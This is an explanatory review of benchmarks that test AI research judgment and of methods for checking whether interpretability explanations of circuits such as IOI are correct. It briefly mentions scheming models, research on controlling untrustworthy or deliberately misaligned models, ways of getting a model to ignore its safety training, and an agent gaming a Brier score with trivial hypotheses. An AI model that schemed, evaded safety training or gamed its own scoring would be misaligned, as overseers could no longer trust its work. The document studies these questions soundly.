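When there is no record of what each proposal would have yielded, the preferences of experienced researchers can serve as the right answers. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this for AI safety research in *TASTE*. They started with 93 project proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship program. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have motivated these proposals, such as how to anticipate attacks that a scheming model could devise and that no existing test covers. They then edited the list, added their own questions and kept 45. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and several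 rounds of mostly automated selection reduced these to three per question, or 135 in total.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then rated the proposals. For each question, four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of an experienced full-time researcher) and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

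Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Discussion alone didn't produce this increase, since agreement afterward was only 49% across all levels of confidence. Strong confidence alone didn't either, since agreement on strongly held preferences was 59% before discussion. Averaging the first scores of two discussion partners gave 57%, which suggests that the discussions did more than average the partners' opinions. But the 68% figure comes from only about 60 comparisons.

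Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the discussion transcripts by their main cause. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. A discussion can fix both problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In the formula above, these are disagreements about p and about the values.

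For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimated that other researchers agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The estimate combines scores from separate raters because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%.

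These figures are high partly because the filters removed the close calls. For unfiltered proposals, the original 53% is a better guide to how much researchers agree. Nobody carried out the projects, so a model that matches the labels has predicted which project researchers prefer, but it may still be wrong about which one they would learn more from.

### How models scored

The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. Because 92 pairs is a small sample, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% most of the time. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do as well as Fable 5 would be roughly 52%. Two other results make luck a less likely explanation. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs left after the team removed four proposals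 that appeared especially often. Researchers agreed with each other only about 70% of the time on those 52 pairs, so the gap between them and the model was also smaller than on the full set.

Newer models have not done better. The nine tested models released after Fable 5 scored between 46% and 59%. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the benchmark on later models and found that two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). If a model reliably scored below chance, a researcher could do better than guessing by reversing its choices, but on 92 pairs its score would have to be under about 40% to rule out bad luck.

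Fable 5's average hides a large difference between two kinds of pairs.

| | 74 pairs answering different questions | 18 pairs answering the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 76% | 82% |
| Fable 5, shown the question | 69% | 31% |
| Fable 5, not shown the question | 61% | 47% |

When Fable 5 saw the questions, it came within 7 points of the researchers on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, it usually preferred the one the researchers had rejected. The instructions told people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often did anyway. Hiding the question improved five leading models by an average of 17 points on same-question pairs. There were only 18 of these pairs, too few for precise figures, but almost every model scored around or below chance on them. This matters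 for interpretability because choosing between rival explanations of one behavior is more like choosing between two answers to the same question than between answers to different questions.

Baig and colleagues also asked models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. Fable 5's judgments of importance correlated at 0.75 with its own preferences but at only 0.23 with the researchers' labels. Its judgments of novelty correlated at 0.12 with its own preferences and 0.36 with the labels. The model could apparently recognize novelty, which the researchers valued, but gave it little weight in its own preferences. Both the researchers and the models tended to prefer the proposal that the models considered harder to complete, so their preferences don't behave like a ratio of value to effort.

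### Two objections to the comparison

One reader objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their judgments while the models worked alone. Human agreement was clearly better than chance only after discussion, so a fair test might let several models debate. One of the benchmark's creators replied that varying how long a model reasons is a more principled way to increase its effort, because a capable reasoning model should use that time better than a script that imitates a discussion. He conceded that a fairer conclusion would be that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgments. Nobody has shown whether models would do as well as those pairs if they could debate.

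Another reader thought that neither side had put in enough work. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate fifteen proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models used few tokens and could not search the web. A side study in the paper partly supports this objection. Researchers compared longer proposals without discussing them and agreed only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the researchers had needed both more time and a discussion.

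More time might also have changed which proposals looked good. Baig and colleagues think the best machine-written proposals can seem comparable to human ones when researchers have up to 30 minutes to review them, partly because that time is limited. In December 2025, the team had generated 40 proposals with an earlier system, picked the two it liked best and entered them in a real selection round at Anthropic without revealing where they came from. The reviewers ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

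### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

The probability in the forecast is the easiest part to score, because it can eventually be checked against the experiment's result. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The resulting system was right on 77% of the 1,585 test pairs, while models without this training did no better than guessing. On ideas in natural language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

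Models can learn to predict some results better than experts. But an idea that does better on a benchmark for well-known reasons may teach researchers less than one that fails unexpectedly. Published ideas have also passed a selection process, unlike the ideas on an agent's raw list. The system was 63.6% accurate on 35 unpublished ideas.

A research team could apply the same approach to interpretability by asking an agent for a probability before each experiment. If pᵢ is the probability it gives hypothesis i, and oᵢ is 1 if the test supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is

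B = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Because the agent also chooses the hypotheses, it could propose only near certainties, such as that removing a whole layer will change a model's output, and give each one a probability of 0.99. If they all came true, its score would be an almost perfect 0.0001, even though nobody would have learned anything.

### Ratings before and after the work

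Another way to test a forecast is to carry out the ideas and see whether people still like them. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Ratings fell more for the language model's ideas than for the experts' ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. This erased the lead that the model's ideas had held when experts rated them before they were carried out.

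Random assignment avoids part of the problem with ordinary research records, because the researchers didn't pick the ideas they thought would succeed. But the 43 projects took more than 4,000 hours of expert work, and each was only one person's attempt. Reviewers rated the finished papers, so a good idea could still score badly if the person assigned to it struggled with the experiments.

### Citations and later research

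Citations are much cheaper to collect. The researchers behind *TastyBench*, an early-stage project from 2025, used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. With C(t) as the number of citations after t months, they fitted a line

C(t) = a + bt

and ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by b. A language model then compared short summaries of the papers in pairs, and the researchers checked whether its ranking matched. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly.

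The test had no human baseline, so it can't show that people would have done better. The researchers suspect, with good reason, that citation velocity is a flawed proxy. It measures how quickly a paper gathers citations, which depends partly on fashion and on how well known its authors are. The researchers also excluded papers with fewer than 20 citations, so the models ranked moderate and great successes but no clear failures.

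Another approach is to compare a model's proposals with what researchers did next. *IdeaTaste* applies this to whole research communities, and a smaller test from 2026 applied it to single papers. The testers hid everything in four AI safety papers except the main finding, and asked seven models to propose the missing follow-up experiments. On all four papers, with 64 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered more of them on average than the more capable Fable 5. The choice of paper mattered more than the choice of model. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another.

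Comparing a model's proposed experiments with those in a published paper rewards the model for proposing the same ones. If it proposes a better experiment, it gets no credit. This may not matter much in a narrow case, because some control experiments are necessary for almost any convincing argument. But when a finding could lead in many reasonable directions, one paper shows only one of them.

### Designing experiments and choosing questions

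Models do much better when someone has already chosen the problem and the result has a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate agent, the same for every model, wrote the code. This prevented a good programmer from looking like a good experimenter. The score was a ratio:

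multiplier = computing power the expert used / computing power the model used

for reaching the same result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing power as the best expert attempts. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the whole range is above 1.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final results have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration. The main change is that models need less computing power to reach a given score. *TasteVal* measures promise in a limited sense, because an agent that keeps picking uninformative experiments will use more computing power. But the value of solving the problem, which is the part of the forecast people find hardest to agree on, is fixed in advance.

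*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) provides similar evidence from political science. It compares AI research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

A model can also judge whether a proposed method is sound before anyone runs it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. Such a judgment could keep an agent from running experiments that can't answer the question they were designed for. It would not help the agent choose between two sound experiments when one of them tests something trivial.

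### How far TASTE applies to interpretability

TASTE covers AI safety research and includes very little interpretability. The original human proposals were about controlling untrustworthy models, building deliberately misaligned ones for study, and supervising models that are more capable than people. When the team had Opus 4.6 write new proposals, the prompt ruled out mechanistic interpretability beyond simple probes (classifiers trained on activations), including SAEs and circuit analysis, because another team handled that work. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well a model judges hypotheses about attention heads or features.

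The proposals are also much larger than most interpretability hypotheses. Each describes a four-month project for a small team, while an agent can often test a claim about one head in GPT-2 Small in less time than a researcher spent reading a single TASTE proposal. When a test is that quick, an agent may as well run it instead of forecasting the result. Forecasts matter more for choices that require a lot of compute or time, such as whether to train a new set of SAEs on a large model or spend months on one theory of how it represents its goals. Those choices are closer to the ones in TASTE, so the models' poor results are some reason to be cautious about letting them decide.

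The same causes of disagreement probably apply here too. Someone who doubts that SAE features are real parts of a model will think a hypothesis about one is less likely to be true, and someone who wants practical monitoring tools will value it differently from someone who wants a complete explanation. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it is less likely to settle either of these differences.

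For small hypotheses whose experiments need few resources, a better test than TASTE is possible. A team could collect several hundred of these hypotheses, have researchers and models forecast the results, and then run every experiment, including those that everyone expected to be dull. This would show who predicts results well, and the results would cover hypotheses that would otherwise have been rejected without testing. The researchers would still have to judge how much each result had taught them, but they could do so after seeing it.

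## Does agreement with published human explanations show that a machine's explanation is right?

An easy way to grade an agent's explanations is to give it a circuit that people have already explained, withhold their explanation, and measure how closely the agent's matches it. This works only if the published explanation is right and the agent derived its own from the evidence. Haklay and colleagues checked both assumptions with their circuit-analysis agent and found problems with each.

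### Six published circuits as an answer key

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, it received example sentences and could request attention maps, patching experiments and the "logit lens", which applies the model's final step to a component's output to see which tokens that output makes more likely.

One of the heads the agent studied was 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), a name mover in the IOI circuit. The agent saw that the head put 0.81 to 0.87 of its attention on the recipient's name. The agent proposed, among other things, that the head finds the recipient of a gift, finds whoever isn't acting, or just attends to names in certain positions. To tell these apart, it tried verbs such as "talked to", reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting.

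After analyzing every component, the system sorted them into groups with a shared function. The answers came from published analyses of six circuits.

| Task | Model | What the model has to do | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | Name the recipient | 18 | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | Name the recipient | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | Give a war an end year after its start year | 12 | 2 |
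| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | Supply the last letter of an acronym | 8 | 3 |
| Colored objects | GPT-2 XL | Recall an object's color | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Llama-7B | Recall what a box contains | 61 | 4 |

As the judge, GPT-5 compared the machine's descriptions with the published ones. Three accuracy measures covered the descriptions of single components, the descriptions of whole groups, and the assignment of components to groups.

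The agent's results looked competitive with the experts' explanations, but the agent did no better than a baseline that read a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one pass. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, found a similar result for written explanations of SAE features. Their agent averaged 81.6%, and a one-pass method averaged 83.8%. Either the extra experiments added little, or the scores couldn't measure what they added.

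### Doubtful entries in the answer key

Some disagreements between the agent and the experts do not appear to be the agent's fault. The answer key for Pythia-160M lists one previous-token head, which should attend mainly to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples and found that the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of them.

The label comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which included a head if ablating it hurt performance and it scored above 10% on a test for its type. That threshold was reasonable for testing whether a model keeps using the same algorithm as training continues. But a head can meet it while behaving as its label describes only part of the time, and an answer key uses the label as a full account of the head. Labels can also go out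 of date. Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 started acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at about 30 billion. The answer key describes the finished model and lists the head as an induction head.

The entity-tracking circuit has 40 "value fetcher" heads, which should attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues ran all of them on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in more than half the examples, and one head did so in just 2%. For five heads, the output usually favored a wrong object from the prompt. The original researchers could still be right, because many weak contributions can add up. But a machine that gave the 2% head a different role might also be right, and it would score lower for disagreeing with the published explanation. Another head appears in three of the four published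 groups, so an answer that gives it only one role can't fully match that explanation.

Researchers have questioned labels in the original IOI circuit too. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, rescored the heads and replaced one of the three published duplicate token heads with a higher-scoring one. *Input swap graphs*, a post by one of the IOI paper's authors, describes head 9.7, a weak backup name mover, as poorly characterized in the paper and reports that it also tracks gender. An agent that reported the role of gender would have found something new, but a comparison with the original label would have given it no credit.

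A fixed rule can label the same attention head differently when the inputs change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles to heads automatically from attention statistics, and with the same model and rule, the labels agreed for 77–87% of heads across different draws of inputs. An agent that disagrees with the published labels on a fifth of the heads may therefore be doing about as well as a careful second analysis would.

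### The same answer by different routes

A comparison of final answers also doesn't show how the system reached them. The agent tested its hypotheses on new sentences, which the one-pass baseline could not do, but both could get the same score.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* shows that agents can score the same using different methods. It tested HYVE, a hypothesis-testing agent built for the study, and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 circuits. Both identified the circuit's overall task 77% of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the model for only 15 of the 31 circuits, and for four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. HYVE described the individual components better, so a more detailed score captured some of the difference.

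An agent's summary can also be correct when its full write-up contains a mistake. In its write-up on head 9.9, the agent claimed that the head carries positional information and not the identity of a name. But *Input swap graphs* reports that giving the head a different sentence as input usually had little effect on the model's output if the recipient's name was the same, so the head's output does seem to carry the name. The agent's short summary left the claim out, so a grader would have had to check the research in the full write-up, as well as compare the summary with the published label, to find the error.

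### What the model already knew

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. It recalled the published roles and the heads that perform them, although it wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, recalled the circuit less accurately, for example listing two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads. Its faulty memory, as well as the answer key, could therefore have influenced its judgments.

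This memorization would have been easy to miss. Claude didn't mention during its analyses that it recognized the task, didn't use the original paper's terms in most of its explanations, and made mistakes even though it effectively knew the answers.

Other researchers have looked for recall in the agents' transcripts. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents rebuilt three published AI tools for biology, and a language model checked whether they used details that the supplied materials didn't contain. The model found clear evidence of recall in 7 of 72 attempts and suggestive evidence in another 17. Of these 24 attempts, 17 involved the same tool. But this method detects recall only when it leaves a trace in the transcript, and Claude's IOI analyses left little trace of it.

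Researchers can also ask an agent to identify the work it is reproducing. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that agents given anonymized research materials could rarely name the paper. This is good evidence that the agents were not directly recalling those papers. It is weaker evidence against guessing, because a model may predict a finding without having read about it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said every time that it didn't recognize the circuit, but then suggested that early heads link objects to boxes and late heads retrieve the right object, which broadly matches the published account.

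Some of the answer keys make it easy to guess correct answers without running an experiment. In the greater-than circuit, one group is four MLPs and the other is eight attention heads, so anyone who sorts the components by type gets the grouping exactly right. In the entity-tracking circuit, a system that called every head a value fetcher would match a published label for 40 of the 61 heads.

### Adding noise to the evidence

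To find out whether the systems used their experimental results, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

At α = 0 the system receives the true result, and at α = 1 it receives only the shuffled result. The researchers ran the agent and the baseline on IOI three times at each of seven noise levels. Accuracy changed little at lower levels but fell substantially once α passed 0.7.

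If Claude had only recited the published circuit, the noise would have made little difference. The drop shows that both systems relied at least partly on the results. It doesn't show how much memory helped when the results were clean, because a model could use a real attention pattern to recognize a name mover and then recall the rest.

The flat stretch at lower noise levels is also ambiguous. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the right name and almost none on any other token. At α = 0.6, the name keeps about 0.32, while 0.48 moves to a random token. If each sentence is shuffled differently, the random token changes from sentence to sentence, but the name still gets about 0.32. A system could detect this pattern across several sentences without remembering anything.

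A sharper test would be to ask the system about one head but give it clean results from another. It would be relying on the evidence if it described the head that produced the results, and on memory if it gave the published role of the head it was asked about.

### Circuits built to have known answers

Researchers can avoid published circuits by building their own. The HYVE team's benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small transformers that perform tasks such as counting and sorting. A compiler produced each transformer from a short program, and further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each component's job the same. The researchers could therefore read each component's correct role from the program. They left out two IOI circuits because agents might remember the answers.

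The best model chose the correct role label from five options for 79% of the components. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 44%. The best score for identifying a circuit's overall task was 83%, but written descriptions of components scored at most 0.59 out of 1.

Experiments did help on this benchmark. When the researchers removed the stage in which HYVE tests its hypotheses, the share of tasks it identified correctly fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. This result may differ from Haklay and colleagues' because HYVE couldn't rely on published answers, but the two studies also used different agents and baselines.

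The circuits in the benchmark are much simpler than most natural ones, with about two components each on average. The team therefore also tested models on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The circuit came from a paper that one team member co-wrote, published after the tested models' reported training cutoffs. Human raters judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, GPT-5.4 described 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described 1. But Llama-3-8B wasn't compiled from a program, so people had to write the reference answers, which could be wrong.

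### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no reference answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They exchanged two sets of weights separately. The key and query weights (KQ) determine where a head attends, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it writes to the residual stream. The distance between two heads is

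distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where each JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It is a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and equals zero if the swap changes nothing. The researchers measured the distance between every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples.

They then used a silhouette score to measure how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, it compares the average distance to the other heads in its group with the average distance to the nearest other group. If these are 0.1 and 0.2, the head scores (0.2 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.5. The best score is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The greater-than circuit has only one group of attention heads, so they tested the other five circuits.

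| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean | One-pass baseline, mean | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.739 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.034 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.506 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.318 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.378 |

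The published groups beat random ones on every circuit, so the experts' groupings capture something about how the heads behave. Their scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 1, especially for colored objects. The agent averaged higher than the baseline on the two IOI circuits but not on the other three, and results varied a lot between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the published 0.16. Those runs may have found a better grouping than the experts did, or the score may measure something other than shared function.

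The last column uses a Kendall correlation to show whether groupings with higher silhouette scores also agreed more with the published groups. Ignoring ties, 0.739 means that about 87% of pairs of groupings have the same order in both rankings, while 0.034 means about 52%, hardly better than chance. The weak result for Pythia-160M is difficult to interpret. The swap test may not work well there, or the published groups may be poor, since they include the doubtful previous-token head. Four of the seven groups also contain only one head, so they have no within-group distance to measure.

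### What a coherent group leaves open

The swap test can support the claim that a system has grouped heads by shared function, but it doesn't prove it. A swap may have little effect because neither head matters much, or because other heads compensate, as the backup name movers do in IOI. *Input swap graphs* illustrates the problem with a program that adds two numbers and reports only whether the sum is odd or even. Replacing a sum of 4 with 10 doesn't change the output, even though the stored value is different. The post recommends measuring the model's full output probabilities to make such coincidences less likely, and Haklay and colleagues did so.

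Experiments on whole layers also suggest caution. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium by overwriting one layer's weights with the other's. For 98 pairs, the output changed only slightly, and it would be surprising if so many pairs of layers did the same job. The results also depended on the kind of swap. Having two layers trade places never disturbed the output more than overwriting one of them did. Haklay and colleagues had the heads trade weights, so copying one head's weights over the other's might have produced different distances.

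The test can also make two heads that do the same job look unrelated. They may write their results in different directions of the residual stream, and if later heads read only one of those directions, a swap would disrupt the model.

Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found. Its main limitation is that it never uses the written explanations. Suppose a system groups the IOI heads perfectly, but its explanation swaps their roles, so that the name movers suppress the subject and the S-inhibition heads copy the recipient's name. Its silhouette score would be the same as with a correct explanation.

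## Does passing causal tests show that an explanation is the model's real mechanism?

When researchers have no answer key they can trust, they can test an explanation on the model itself. If a circuit carries out a behavior, it should still do so after they ablate everything else in the model, and do so less well after they ablate parts of the circuit. A program can run these tests and report exact scores. But in every setting where researchers have looked for a second explanation that passes the tests, they have found one.

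### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues based all three of their tests of the IOI circuit on F, the average logit difference. With M for the model and C for the circuit, the faithfulness gap is

|F(M) − F(C)|

The IOI circuit's gap of 0.46 is about 13% of the model's 3.56, which is where its score of 87% comes from.

A circuit can match the model's logit difference exactly and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either one is enough to get the right name. C₁ alone is then perfectly faithful. The completeness test catches the omission by removing the same heads K from the circuit and from the model, then comparing their logit differences. If K is all of C₁, nothing is left of the proposed circuit and its logit difference drops to about zero, but the model still gets the right name through C₂. The gap between them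 is then as large as the model's original logit difference.

Minimality checks for heads that don't belong. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The test needs K because of redundancy. In a circuit made of both C₁ and C₂, removing one head of C₁ changes nothing until C₂ is gone too. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, but for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

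A full completeness test would require trying every subset of the 26 heads. There are about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them.

### How the ablation changes the score

To run a circuit on its own, researchers must replace the activations they remove with something else, such as zeros. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Wang and colleagues used averages, and the other six studies used activations from another input. Some studies ablated whole components, such as heads, and others ablated only the connections between particular components.

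Miller and colleagues varied such choices on the IOI circuit. Depending on the procedure, the same circuit recovered more than 100% of the model's logit difference or less than 0%, where a negative value means the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections at particular token positions but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, which best fits the original hypothesis, the median recovery was well over 100%.

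The score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit differs from the model on both sentences, but neither average shows this. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Their circuit's scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

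The score also depends on how many sentences are used to compute the replacement averages. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a forum version of the study, reports that averaging over about four sentences reproduces the 87% and that using more raises the score. The suggested reason is that an average over so few sentences still favors particular wrong names.

Some of this variation comes from real differences in what the ablations test, not from measurement error. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but replacing it with zeros destroys information the model needs. The connection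 is therefore part of the correct circuit under one ablation and not under the other, even though the program is known. In IOI, replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves that information, so it tests only how the model chooses between the names.

A later experiment shows how zeroing neurons can mislead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to new questions. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they have on questions about other capitals, the preference barely changed. Their activations were nearly the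 same for every question, so they seem to supply a constant that the model relies on, and nothing suggested that they held information about a particular city.

The result of a causal test also depends on which connections researchers leave in place. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of testing a circuit that a program has found. The strict way keeps only the connections the program selected. The lenient way keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, and it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

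### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

A circuit can also score well by producing the answer in a way that the full model doesn't. The post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication of a 2025 method that trains transformers with mostly zero weights and then prunes them to small circuits for single tasks. In one task, the model has to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that "is" had to follow a male name and "when" a female one. Pruning still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task, but no circuit for the nonsense task should have existed.

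On the real task, one head in the full model attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and it works only because the parts left after pruning respond to names and little else. Someone studying the circuit would therefore learn a mechanism that the full model doesn't have.

Testing circuits on new inputs showed the problem most clearly. In a simplified version of IOI, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Pruning used only sentences in which the two had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 pruned circuits that did well on the original sentences gave the right pronoun almost no probability. These results concern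 one pruning method, mostly with zero ablation, and the researcher expects some other methods to be more faithful. They show that a circuit can score well on the sentences used to find it while using the wrong algorithm.

### Many explanations of one small network

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether explanations were identifiable in networks small enough for a program to list the candidate explanations. One network had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

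An even smaller network, built by hand, shows how two explanations can both fit. ReLU is a standard operation that turns negative numbers into zero. For inputs A and B, let

h₁ = ReLU(A − B + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(B − A + 1)

h₃ = ReLU((h₁ − h₂)/2)

h₄ = ReLU((h₂ − h₁)/2)

output = h₃ + h₄

| A, B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
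| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A logical description of this network needs a cutoff above which a neuron counts as "on". If the cutoff for h₁ and h₂ is 1.5, h₁ is on only for "A without B", and h₂ only for "B without A". If the cutoff is 0.5, h₁ is off only for "B without A", and h₂ only for "A without B", so each neuron now detects the other case by turning off. With either cutoff, h₃ is on exactly when h₁ is on and h₂ is off, h₄ is on in the reverse case, and the output is right for all four inputs. The two explanations therefore differ on which neuron detects which case, even though both fit the network's behavior.

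Intervening on h₁ does not settle which explanation is right. If we run the network on 0, 0 but set h₁ to 2, its value on 1, 0, the explanation with the higher cutoff predicts an output of 1 and the one with the lower cutoff predicts 0. The network outputs 0.5, which is equally far from both predictions.

Méloux and colleagues' XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and used interventions to look for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

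When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation.

Networks this small have far more capacity than XOR requires, whereas a language model that must do thousands of things may allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a network on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

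### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for an algorithm to match a network. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network's state, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies this to IOI with an algorithm that has one internal variable, the order of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second person named is the giver, so the algorithm answers with the first, "Mary". If we copy in the variable's value from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver, the algorithm answers "John" instead. If the network uses the same algorithm, copying the corresponding part of its activations should make it answer "John"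 too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

The variable need not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers train an alignment map φ to find it. The map rewrites an activation h as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. An intervention replaces those numbers with the ones from another sentence and then reverses the map:

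h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the variable's numbers taken from φ(h_other))

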